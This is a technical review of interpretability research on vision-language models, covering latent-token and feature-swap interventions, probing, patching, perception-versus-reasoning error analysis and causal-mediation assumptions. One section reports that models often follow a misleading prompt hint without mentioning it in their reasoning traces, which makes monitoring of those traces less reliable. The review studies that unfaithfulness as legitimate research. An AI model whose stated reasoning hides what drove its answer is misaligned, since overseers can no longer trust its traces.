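Some models do part of their reasoning without words by feeding their last hidden state back in as the next input. The models' designers hope that these inputs, called latent tokens, hold visual details that are hard to describe. A researcher can't edit a single fact in a latent token as they could in a sentence, but they can overwrite the whole token.

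In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set every latent token in a model called Monet to the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on one visual benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. In a second model, trained to plan routes, they replaced the latent tokens with noise of the same mean and spread, and again found little effect. Only values close to zero caused a large drop, and only in one version of that model, which began to repeat itself. Disruption explains that drop better than lost visual information does.

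A small effect could mean that the model got the same information from the original image, which was still in its context. Li and colleagues therefore tested what the tokens contained. Latent tokens from different images and tasks were very similar, and became more so as the model produced more of them. The researchers also wrote 30 questions about the image regions that Monet's latent tokens should have described. Monet answered 76.67% correctly with the image, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than guessing from the question text. Thirty questions is a small test, but all three results suggest that the tokens carried little usable visual information.

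### Image features inserted into the trace

Other models do depend on non-verbal steps. In *Visual Scaffolding*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking to request parts of the image while it reasons. A small added network selects matching image features and inserts them into the trace, where later tokens can attend to them. The two tasks were counting objects in crowded scenes and following curves that cross.

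To test the inserted features, the researchers replaced them with features from other places in the same image, leaving the original image tokens unchanged. Replacing every inserted block cut counting accuracy from 55.48% to 2.38% and curve-tracing accuracy from 59.44% to 2.78%. On smaller samples, replacing a single block in the middle of the trace lowered accuracy by 22.6 and 41.7 points, respectively. The average drops were the same when the replacement vectors were matched in size to the originals, so unusual vector sizes do not explain the drops.

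These drops measure how much the trained model depends on the inserted features, not how much the features help. Shao and colleagues also trained a version on the same data without inserted features, and it traced 53.06% of the curve images correctly. At the setting used for the replacement tests, the inserted features improved curve tracing by about 6 points, while replacing them with wrong features lowered accuracy by nearly 57. The wrong features must have misled the model, because losing the right ones would not explain so large a drop. On counting, the version without features scored only 7.38%, so the benefit of the features was nearly as large as the drop from replacing them.

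The features could also influence the reasoning without changing its words, an effect that editing the visible text would miss. When the researchers replaced one block and forced the model to follow the same text up to its next request, the model selected different parts of the image in 55 of 84 counting examples and 71 of 96 curve examples.

### Crops and drawings

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), Liu, Pan and colleagues compared two edits to the reasoning of models that use a zoom tool. One replaced each crop with a crop from elsewhere in the image. The other had GPT-4o introduce mistakes into the text. The table shows the change in accuracy on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, in percentage points:

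| Model | Mistakes in the text | Crops from the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Model trained to choose informative crops | −17.8 | −3.7 |

For the first two models, the effect of wrong crops was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning. But the comparison is uneven, because a mistake in the text can state a wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually lacks the right evidence and the model still has the full image. The researchers also kept the text fixed when they changed the crops, so a description of the original crop could remain in the trace.

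Many of the original crops were also uninformative. A separate model could answer the question from the crops alone in only 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's cases and 59% of DeepEyes's. Swapping one uninformative crop for another should change little. The third model, which the researchers rewarded for small crops that were enough to answer the question, reached 76%. Its accuracy depended more on having the right crops, which fits this explanation.

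Researchers can run this kind of test on closed models when an external tool produces the intermediate image. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan et al., 2026) let models request marks, lines or crops, which a separate program applied to the image before returning it. In another condition, the program returned plausible but wrong drawings. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% when it reasoned only in text, 44.6% with the ordinary drawings and 42.3% with the wrong ones. For o3, the scores were 43.5%, 43.8% and 39.3%. Both models did worse with wrong drawings than with ordinary ones, even though the ordinary ones gave them little or no benefit over text alone. The ordinary drawings were often inaccurate too, so these differences probably understate how much the models depend on what the program returns.

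### Whether the trace reveals what drove the answer

A reader of a trace may want to know whether the answer came from the image or from text in the prompt. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this with MathVerse problems that appeared entirely in the image. They added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given a particular answer. The hint was the only prompt text relevant to the solution, so a model that switched to the hinted answer had followed the text over the image.

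A second model, acting as a monitor, then read the trace. In one version, the researchers told it there might have been a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the first model had relied mainly on the image or on text.

The reasoning-trained models often mentioned the hint, so the first monitor could detect its influence. The second monitor did worse on these models because their long traces contained plausible references to the diagram. The ordinary instruct models seldom mentioned the hint, but the errors in their traces were easier to spot. In one trace, the model calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this was not an option, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The instruct models were from the older Qwen2.5-VL family and the reasoning models from Qwen3-VL, so the contrast may not be due to reasoning training alone.

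Traces can also leave out visual evidence that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested this in eight open models by removing one object from each image. It compared the resulting shift in answer probabilities with whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. Some traces omitted an object whose removal had a large effect, while others mentioned an object whose removal had little effect. Explanations written after the answer matched the size of the shift better than traces written before the answer.

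Trace editing cannot test the influence of an object that the trace omits, because there is no sentence about it to change. A model could follow every edit to its trace and still base part of its answer on something in the image that it never mentioned.

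## Sorting wrong answers into perception and reasoning failures

Suppose the model answers "three" to the example question, although the quadrant holds a green circle, a yellow star and a green square. The model could have gone wrong in several ways, and a different intervention should correct each one.

| What went wrong | In the example | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model never extracted the fact | No hidden state holds the star's colour | Stating in words that the star is yellow |
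| The model extracted the fact but did not use it | The image tokens encode a yellow star, but the answer does not depend on that | Strengthening the stored colour, or stating it in words |
| The text prior overrode the fact | The colour reached the answer, but a habit of answering "three" outweighed it | Weakening the prior |
| The inference was faulty | The model used the right colours and miscounted | Giving the same facts to a better reasoner |

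Stating the colour in words could correct the answer in either of the first two cases, so a corrected answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the colour or stored it without using it. To separate these cases, researchers check whether the colour is represented in the hidden states.

### Finding a fact and showing that the model uses it

The usual tool is a probe trained to predict the fact from hidden states. If it predicts accurately on new images, the states contain enough information to work out the fact. But the information may be in tokens or in a form that later layers don't use. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. If the states hold each object's colour and position, a powerful enough probe could learn to count green objects even if the model never counts them.

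A related tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. It requires no training, but it too shows only what a state contains.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, probed and patched the same four models. Probes recovered facts such as an object's colour from the image tokens. For patching, they swapped the image tokens' hidden states between matched images with different answers. In early and middle layers, this pushed the model towards the other image's answer more often than a control swap did. The effect was less consistent in the last layers, although a probe could still recover some of the facts there. By then, the relevant information had probably already passed to the text tokens, so the copy left in the image tokens no longer affected the answer.

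### When a stored location reaches the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied when an object's location starts to affect the answer. They asked ten models which quadrant of a photograph contained a named object. For each quadrant, they averaged the hidden states at the word naming the object. They then added five times the difference between two quadrants' averages to the hidden state at that word in a new run. The score was how often this moved the answer to the new quadrant, minus how often a random change of the same size did.

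The change had almost no effect in the earliest layers. Its effect peaked between layers 8 and 32, depending on the model, and reached 32.5 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B. Earlier work had found location information in early layers, so the models seem to store a location well before the answer depends on it.

In eight of the ten models, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the effect to less than one point. The effect stayed positive in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. Wang and Xu conclude that step-by-step prompts suppress this route from the object's word to the answer.

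However, they measured the effect on the very next word, where a model told to think step by step does not normally answer. When they repeated the test in three models just before each wrote its answer, the change again raised the score of the new quadrant, so the location could still affect the answer later. Under step-by-step prompts, pushing the location towards a wrong quadrant also lowered final accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that had done reasonably well with such prompts.

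### Pictures that contradict the prior

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to detect the blue, or its prior that bananas are yellow may have overridden the colour it detected. Two studies test this with images from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) that show objects with well-known colours, such as strawberries, in unusual ones.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten models on 493 of these images. The share of images for which the final layer scored the colour in the image above the usual colour ranged from 58% (InternVL2-8B) to 96% (LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B). Between the images on which a model succeeded and those on which it failed, the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured and ordinary pictures was similar, and the confidence of linear probes differed by less than 0.03. The researchers conclude that the models saw the colour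 but failed to act on it.

The probes only partly support this, because a state can encode that a banana looks odd without encoding that it is blue. The study's limitations section suggests that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the states encode the attribute itself or something correlated with it.

The study also reports that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicted a model's success rate, with a correlation of 0.847, while encoding strength did not. The first result is nearly true by definition, because the study counts a success whenever the image's colour has the higher final score.

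The researchers next patched states from the ordinary picture into the run on the recoloured one. Replacing every token's state at one middle layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour. This result is also nearly guaranteed, because replacing every state at a layer amounts to showing the model the ordinary picture. "Yellow" then matches both the model's prior and the banana in that picture.

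Patching only some of the tokens is more informative. Patching the image tokens alone changed 51% to 84% of answers, while patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2%, so at these layers the colour information was still mainly in the image tokens. But in these runs the model had used the image correctly. To explain the failures, a researcher has to strengthen the colour information in runs where the model ignored it.

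The study similarly added the average difference between recoloured and ordinary states to every token. At the best layer tested, this corrected 16 of InternVL2's roughly 48 errors but made six correct answers wrong. Some of the failures were therefore reversible, but this only weakly supports the claim that the models already perceive well and just need to use what they perceive.

### The same picture with two questions

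Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by reporting what the image shows when the question is about general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* showed five models a recoloured object and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour it usually is. Accuracy was at least 86% on the first question. On the second, it was over 91% with an ordinary picture but only 17.7% to 55.7% with a recoloured one. The models had learned that strawberries are red, but they often answered "blue" when the picture showed a blue one.

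The researchers kept the cases in which a model correctly answered both the question about the picture and the question about general knowledge, then copied the last token's state from each run into the other. The copied states changed the answers in the second half of the network. States from the picture run took effect 3 to 19 layers earlier than states from the general-knowledge run.

They then switched off a small group of attention heads that patching had identified as important. This changed 68% to 96% of answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about its colour in the picture. They conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it.

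Part of this asymmetry comes from how the researchers selected the heads. The two runs used different questions, so the method favoured heads that respond to the question's wording. When the researchers selected heads by changing the image instead, switching those heads off changed up to 40.6% of answers about the picture. This is still below the 68% to 96%, so the asymmetry remains, but reading the picture depends on particular heads more than the main experiment suggests.

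### Following the image on request

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, extended the comparison to five kinds of fact: colour, count, size, weight, and place or time. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 items, each with an image that contradicts common knowledge. Each item is tested twice, once with a prompt to consider only the image and once with a prompt to ignore it. It counts as correct only if the model prefers the right answer both times.

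Six models averaged 14.7%, below the 25% expected from random choice, so they were not guessing. They followed the image correctly 45.7% of the time and ignored it correctly 68.9% of the time. These three averages imply that the models preferred the same answer under both instructions in about 85% of cases.

When a sentence stated the same fact in place of the image, the models followed it 73.9% of the time. They ignored it 69.5% of the time, about as often as they ignored the image. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as a failure to use visual evidence. But the model has to extract the fact from the image, whereas the sentence states it outright, so poor extraction could produce the same difference.

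To rule that out, they trained a network to redraw images from the image tokens' final hidden states. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, then tested it on pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. The three models they used scored close to zero on this task, but people who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the abnormal number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases.

The network had never seen five-legged animals in training, so the extra leg must have come from the image tokens. The tokens evidently held the outline of each leg, but people counted the legs, so the result does not show that the model had represented the number five. Whether this counts as successful perception depends on whether perception is supposed to supply the shapes or the count.

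Fine-tuning only on place and time questions raised the average score to 52.7%. Colour questions improved greatly, while count and weight questions stayed low. The models evidently learned to follow the instruction for facts they can read directly from the image, but the training helped much less with facts that require a further step.

### Why last-token patching worked in some studies

*Arbitration Failure* also patched the last token alone, which switched at most 1% of answers to the usual colour and left 90% to 98% unchanged. The researchers conclude that this method, which is standard for text models, fails in vision-language models. Differences in study design explain why the other two conflict studies used it successfully.

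| Study | What differed between the runs | What the researchers replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arbitration Failure* | The image | The last token's state at one middle layer | 0–1% of answers switched to the usual colour |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | The question | The last token's state at each layer in turn | Most answers changed in late layers |
| Li and colleagues | The instruction | The last token's attention outputs across a band of layers, in fine-tuned models | Answers shifted in middle and upper layers |

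At a middle layer, the last token may not yet have received the colour, and it can still receive it from the unpatched image tokens in later layers. At the final layer, the model predicts its next word from the last token's state alone, so copying that state must also copy the answer. The 0–1% result therefore applies to one depth in the network and does not show that the method fails in general. Also, when the runs differ only in the question, the image is the same in both, so the image tokens contain no evidence that conflicts with the patch.

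### "Encoded but Disconnected"

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tried to classify individual errors, using 200 wrong answers from each of three models on POPE, the object-presence benchmark. For each error, he checked whether the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at any layer in a middle range, and whether the wrong answer matched the model's general leaning, which he measured as "yes" for LLaVA-1.5 and "no" for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

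| Class | Wrong answer matches the leaning | Correct answer ranked first in a middle layer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-Override | Yes | Either | 26% | 79% | 42% |
| Encoded-but-Disconnected | No | Yes | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Perception Failure | No | No | 0% | 12% | 50% |

The category names overstate what the definitions establish. If Qwen fails to see a fork and answers "no", the error counts as Prior-Override because Qwen usually leans towards "no". LLaVA is classified as leaning towards "yes", yet 148 of its 200 errors were wrong "no" answers.

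The correct answer ranked first in some middle layer for 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. Zhang reports that this happened in 95% to 100% of the errors where the model wrongly said "no", and in under 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". A middle layer that ranked "yes" first for every question, whatever the image, would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the models knew the answer and failed to give it. Qwen's class counts don't quite fit these figures, since the correct answer ranked first in a middle layer for 18 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers, so the explanation is strongest for LLaVA. Running the logit lens on questions that the model correctly answered "no" would test this explanation.

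Zhang then used patching to test whether the middle-layer signal affected the answer. He copied states from questions the model had answered correctly into the runs with errors, and counted how often the wrong answer changed to the correct one. This never happened in 50 attempts for LLaVA or 44 for Qwen, and in InternVL3 it happened at most once in 50 at any position and layer. He concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but that this signal does not cause the model's final answer.

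The design makes the null result almost inevitable. Zhang required the two questions to have different correct answers so that a patch could not copy over the right answer. Suppose the model wrongly says "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The other question must then be one that the model correctly answered "no". Copying the model's state from that question adds evidence for "no", the error that the patch was supposed to fix. The patch also overwrites the "yes" signal whose influence Zhang wanted to measure.

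The null result does not show that the signal is inactive, and nothing else in the study shows that the model encoded the answer. Supporting that claim would require showing that the signal depends on whether the object is in the picture, and that weakening the signal in correct runs makes the model fail.

One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. But a random vector of the same size corrected 7 of those 50, and only 0.3% of the head's attention went to the image. Disruption may therefore explain much of the effect of patching the head.

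Zhang also added LLaVA's middle-layer prediction to its final output. This corrected 122 of 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and none of 51 Prior-Override errors. He treats this as evidence that the classes are real. But a constant push towards "yes" would have the same result, since it would correct wrong "no" answers but not wrong "yes" answers. Zhang acknowledges that applying one such correction to every question does not raise overall accuracy.

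### Supplying the description or the reasoning

Instead of looking inside a model, researchers can replace one of its abilities with a stronger model's and see which errors disappear. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, do this with a method called PARA. They took the errors of four models on 17 benchmarks, using 200 questions from each, and made two substitutions:

- **Better perception:** Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Luna describes the image without seeing the question, and the original model answers with the help of that description.
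- **Better reasoning:** the original model describes the image without seeing the question, and one of the stronger models answers from that description. The error counts as recovered only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself.

The table gives the percentage of errors that each substitution recovered for two of the models, with better perception first:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemma-3-27B |
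|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 46 / 57 | 47 / 54 |
| MME (broad visual abilities) | 38 / 47 | 79 / 51 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 15 / 6 | 18 / 9 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 70 / 70 | 46 / 54 |
| Mean of all 17 | 43 / 36 | 48 / 36 |

On MME, Qwen gained more from better reasoning than from better perception, and Gemma showed the reverse, so we can't infer what limits a particular model from a benchmark's name.

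The two percentages need not sum to 100. If $P$ is the set of errors that better perception recovers and $R$ the set that better reasoning recovers, then

$$|P \cup R| = |P| + |R| - |P \cap R|$$

For Qwen3-VL-4B on ScienceQA, the percentages sum to 140 because the two substitutions together recovered every error, and both worked on 40% of them. Both can fix the same error if a clearer description would let a weak reasoner succeed and a strong reasoner could succeed with a vague one. On MathVista, the two substitutions together recovered only about 18% of the same model's errors. The rest may require both better perception and better reasoning, or details that no description included.

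Better perception recovered more errors on average than better reasoning in all four models, but it was also tested with more attempts. Yang and colleagues tried each stronger model's description with and without the image and counted any success, which allows up to four attempts per error. Better reasoning was tested with two attempts and had to pass the extra check. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would recover 68% of its errors in four attempts and 44% in two. Luck contributed less than this because real answers are not independent guesses. A control with uninformative descriptions would show how much it contributed.

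### What descriptions lose and leak

A description written without the question can easily omit the detail needed to answer it, such as the exact height of a bar in a chart. The better-reasoning test then fails even if the original model could see the bar, which makes reasoning seem less important than it is. A strong reasoner can also guess what a poor description left out, and a perception failure is then counted as a reasoning failure.

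Descriptions can leak inferences too. If the stronger model writes "two of the three objects in the lower left are green", it has already done the counting, and the original model only has to copy the number. Hiding the question from the stronger model makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because thorough descriptions often include counts and comparisons.

Yang and colleagues checked their descriptions by having each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, and scores in the two conditions were closely related across benchmarks. This suggests that the descriptions keep most of the information the models can use, but they may keep less of it for the questions a model got wrong, which PARA depends on.

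### The case that perception is the main bottleneck

The strongest evidence comes from puzzles designed to test reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied abstract puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few example images and apply it to a new one. They had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could reveal the rule, and then solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

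GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. On ACRE, puzzles about which objects switch on a light, the score of LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore do most of the reasoning once it had good descriptions.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and assigned each error to the first step that failed. On Mini-ARC, 39 of 44 errors began with perception. This rule biases the count towards perception errors, because a model that misreads the examples isn't fairly tested on reasoning. After they added descriptions, perception errors fell to 24 of 37, while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 because the descriptions exposed reasoning failures that perception errors had hidden.

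The prompts also told the model which features to describe, such as objects and their shapes, and choosing the right features is arguably part of solving an abstract puzzle. Even with this help, GPT-4o failed on about 80% of the Mini-ARC puzzles. Both models are also much less capable than current ones, so the size of the gain may be different for current models.

Training results also suggest this. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved scores less on benchmarks where better descriptions corrected more errors. If training improves reasoning more readily than perception, perception failures will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

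### The case that the bottleneck comes later

Xu and colleagues make the best case that errors come from combining visual judgments rather than from making them. They asked four recent models, without a reasoning trace, to name a marked object's colour, compare two groups of dots, judge relative position and identify a partly hidden shape. The models averaged 87.2% to 91.4% across these tasks, where guessing would give 31.3%. When one question combined the judgments, asking which side of a scene had more red circles among partly hidden shapes, average accuracy was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

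The models answered both images of a matched pair correctly 61.8% of the time with a reasoning trace and 21.0% without one. The correct side was also hard to recover from the hidden states before the trace began, and became easier to recover as the model wrote. The models seem to have had the facts at the start and combined them later. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested closer views of the evidence in images that contradict models' priors, and found that crops, boxes and enlarged views helped only in some settings.

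Perceptual errors add up when one question requires many judgments, so a model can be accurate on single judgments and still perceive a whole scene poorly. Qwen3.5-4B identified a partly hidden shape correctly 76.8% of the time. If a scene contained six such shapes and the errors were independent, it would identify all six correctly only 21% of the time.

The gain from reasoning shows that the image tokens held most of the necessary information, which is evidence against a failure in the image encoder. It doesn't show whether the models failed at perception or integration, because a trace can help them combine facts but also lets them examine one shape at a time. To separate the two, a researcher could give the models a written list of every shape, its colour and its side, but no totals, and ask for an answer without a trace. Accuracy near 58.6% would mean that the models fail to combine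 facts they have, while accuracy near 100% would mean that they have difficulty extracting those facts from a crowded scene.

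## Assumptions behind the estimates and how to test them

Medical researchers have to infer direct and indirect effects from data on many people, which requires assumptions. A researcher studying a vision-language model can instead run a combination, such as the original picture with the trace for the recoloured one, and measure the result, so several of the classical assumptions are unnecessary. The remaining assumptions are that the intervention did only what the researcher intended and that the model still works normally under it.

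### What a study of people has to assume

The usual assumption is called sequential ignorability. Kim (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models*, states it as two conditions:

$$T \perp \{M(t),\, Y(t',m)\} \mid X, \qquad M(t) \perp Y(t',m) \mid X,\, T=t$$

$T$ is the treatment, $M(t)$ is the value the mediator takes under treatment $t$, and $Y(t',m)$ is the outcome under treatment $t'$ with the mediator set to $m$. $X$ stands for background facts such as age, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". Assigning the treatment at random satisfies the left-hand condition. The right-hand condition requires that, among patients with the same treatment and background, the mediator's level is unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Kim points out that this can fail even in a randomised trial, for example if sicker patients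 take more aspirin.

Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, single out a further requirement, cross-world independence. A patient's outcome under treatment, with the mediator set to some value, must be independent of the value the mediator would have taken without treatment. No experiment can disprove this, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Without this assumption, the data give only upper and lower limits on the natural effects.

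A replay needs neither assumption. The researcher sets both the image and the trace, so no hidden cause affects which ones are used. If the model always picks its most probable word, each run gives a fixed number, and the effect for one question is the difference between runs. If the model samples its words, the trace and the answer come from separate random draws, so the independence assumption holds by construction. The researcher only has to calculate the effect for each question before averaging over questions.

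### CausalPrune's identification proof

Some work on vision-language models brings the classical assumptions back in anyway. Zheng and colleagues score each image token by how much the output changes when a mask replaces it. Their concern is that tokens from the same picture are correlated. Cars and beaches may often appear together in training pictures, for example, which could make patches of sand look important to a question about the car's colour. In their causal graph, the misleading link runs from a token $V_i$ back to a shared cause $U_I$, then forward through another image token $V_k$ to the output:

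$$V_i \leftarrow U_I \rightarrow V_k \rightarrow Y$$

The paper's appendix gives a proof that holding the question's text tokens fixed blocks this path, but the proof is invalid. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path of this shape only if the variable lies on it, and the text tokens do not. The proof's conclusion rests on the text being independent of $U_I$, the shared cause of the image tokens. But fixing something unrelated to the shared cause leaves the correlation between the image tokens unchanged. The appendix itself states that this correlation remains after conditioning on the text. Holding the other image tokens fixed would block the path, since they are on it.

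The method doesn't need this adjustment because a researcher can mask one token, leave the others alone and run the model again. Zheng and colleagues define their score this way, but computing it takes two forward passes per token, so they approximate it with a single backward pass. The estimates depend on how accurate this approximation is. Zheng and colleagues argue that its error is small because training ends where the loss is flat, but that flatness is with respect to the model's weights, and the error depends on the loss's curvature with respect to the input tokens. Masking a sample of tokens one at a time would measure the error directly.

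The appendix also uses cross-world independence to conclude that the natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, but this doesn't follow without the separate assumption of no interaction. The drug that works only with a protein it activates has a nonzero total effect, yet both of its natural effects are zero. This remains true when nothing is random and every independence assumption holds trivially.

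CausalPrune can still be useful for pruning. When it kept 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens, the average benchmark score was 63.2, compared with 62.5 without the correction for confounding and 63.4 for the full model. These results show that the method keeps a good set of tokens, but not that the scores it assigns to tokens equal their causal effects.

### The intervention changes only what it names

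A KV swap should change only the visual content in the cache, but the code may also misalign positions, round numbers differently or change how the software batches the runs. A self-swap, which puts an image's own entries back, can catch these faults. It can't catch damage from foreign content because it inserts none, so the researcher also swaps in entries from a picture with an irrelevant change, such as a recoloured object outside the quadrant. Osaka and colleagues ran both controls.

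Attention knockout has no self-swap control because there is no neutral way to cut a link. The nearest equivalent is to block a similar number of tokens that should not matter, as Abhinandan and colleagues did with random text.

An intervention can also affect the output through the rule for choosing words, which operates outside the network. Osaka and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a repetition penalty of 1.05, which lowers the scores of words already in the context. This matters little when both runs have the same words up to the intervention. But editing "green" to "yellow" in the trace would also change which colour word the penalty applies to. Turning the penalty off in such experiments avoids the problem.

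### The mediator is complete

An estimate of an indirect effect is too small if the tokens the researcher changes don't include the whole mediator. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* includes the words of the question in its text group but leaves out the special tokens that mark the boundaries of the image and of each turn.

The knockout results suggest that this omission matters. When Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions about relations between objects in photographs, blocking the question's words from the image lowered its performance by 34.9 percentage points, but blocking the final token from the question's words lowered it by only 1.5. If those words were the only carriers of the visual information, the two drops should have been similar. The researchers suggest that the information could have passed through the special tokens, or that the model could have used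 the direct pathway instead. The drops were much closer for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 26.1 and 22.7 points on one set of photographs with two objects.

A researcher can check whether the mediator is missing a part by adding the special tokens to the group and repeating the intervention. If the effect grows, the original mediator was incomplete. It also helps to define the mediator precisely. Zheng and colleagues define it as the hidden states of the other tokens in their main text, but as the hidden state of the token itself in their appendix, and the two definitions would give different direct effects.

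### Earlier states that drive both the trace and the answer

The question's hidden states contain visual information before the trace begins, and they influence both the words of the trace and the final answer. This makes them an intermediate confounder, a variable that is affected by the exposure and affects both the mediator and the outcome. According to Chen and Lin, the standard models for estimating indirect effects do not apply when an intermediate confounder is present.

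Forcing the trace solves most of this problem because the question's states can no longer influence which words appear. They can still influence the answer, however. Full recomputation includes this influence in the direct effect, while a KV swap includes it in the mediator.

The same problem arises when researchers compare traces that the model chose to write. Suppose responses that state the colours early lose less accuracy when image access is cut than responses that don't. The written colours may have helped, or those scenes may have been easier because the hidden states at the question tokens already held the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by choosing which facts the earlier reply would state. Osaka and colleagues compared cutting image access early and late on the same images, which controls for differences between scenes but not for how much the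 model had written before the cut.

### The spliced state is one the model can handle

An intervention can give a model vectors that no ordinary input would produce. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case while comparing ways to shrink the KV cache. One method kept every image entry but rounded its numbers to about two bits each. They measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives each token of the reference answer.

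Over 2,064 conversations, rounding to two bits raised the loss by 6.23, which is equivalent to dividing the typical probability of a correct token by about 500. Making the whole image unreadable raised the loss on the later questions by only 0.32, equivalent to dividing that probability by about 1.4. Rounding to three bits had almost no effect. From the two-bit result alone, a researcher might conclude that the model depended heavily on the image, when most of the damage came from entries the model could no longer interpret.

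Patches that replace only part of a hidden state carry a subtler risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a study of text models. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 for a green square and −1 for a yellow one, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do use $b$, which is 0 for both squares. A researcher now copies the part of the yellow state that lies along the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ into the green run:

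$$h' = h_{green} + u\,u^\top (h_{yellow} - h_{green}) = (1,0) + (-1,-1) = (0,-1)$$

The patch moves $b$ from 0 to −1. If later layers turn a negative $b$ into "yellow", the answer changes and the diagonal seems to carry the colour. But $b$ is the same for both squares in ordinary runs, so the patch would be changing the answer through a route that the model does not normally use to tell their colours apart.

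Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the importance of such cases in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept as correct, and argue that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The dispute leaves it unclear how often a successful partial patch is misleading, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which also suggests a check. Replacing the whole state gives $(-1, 0)$, which leaves $b$ at 0 and the answer unchanged, so a partial patch that works much better than the full one is suspicious. Huang and Wang's experiment with flags replaced only the part of a state related to the country, and would benefit from a comparison with the full patch.

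### Image and trace do not interact

Kim represents interaction with one extra term in a linear model. Without the background variables and the error term, the outcome is

$$Y = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma M + \eta\, TM$$

In the invented counting example, let $T$ be 1 for the real image and $M$ be 1 for the trace written for that image. The four scores give $\alpha = 0.20$, $\beta = 0.20$, $\gamma = 0.60$ and $\eta = -0.10$. The two ways of splitting the total effect agree only when $\eta$ is zero. In a study of people, the estimate of $\eta$ depends on the linear model being right, but with a language model we can calculate $\eta$ by adding and subtracting four measured scores, so there is little reason to assume it is zero or leave it out of a report.

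Chen and colleagues measured a similar interaction between the image and the assistant's earlier replies. Their formula uses the loss $L$ on the next answer when the image entries ($V$), the reply entries ($A$) or both are unreadable:

$$I = L(-V,-A) - L(-V) - L(-A) + L(\text{full})$$

A positive value means that removing both sources raises the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, so each source partly compensates for the absence of the other. Redundancy gives a positive value here and a negative one in the counting example because a higher loss is worse. At three points in the conversations, the interaction was 0.164, 0.049 and −0.115, so its sign evidently depends on where in a conversation it is measured. Every condition also included a caption, so none removed all text about the picture.

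They also chose not to divide any effect by the total effect of the image, because the resulting "direct share" has no sensible meaning when the total is negative or close to zero. The total was negative in 25.3% of the conversations, where predictions improved when the image was unreadable.

### Sampling noise

Even without random sampling of words, results vary with the choice of images and the software settings. Osaka and colleagues estimate the variation between images with a bootstrap. They repeat the following 20,000 times: draw a new set of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the effect. Each draw keeps all of an image's runs together because, if an image has two donor pictures, counting them as independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

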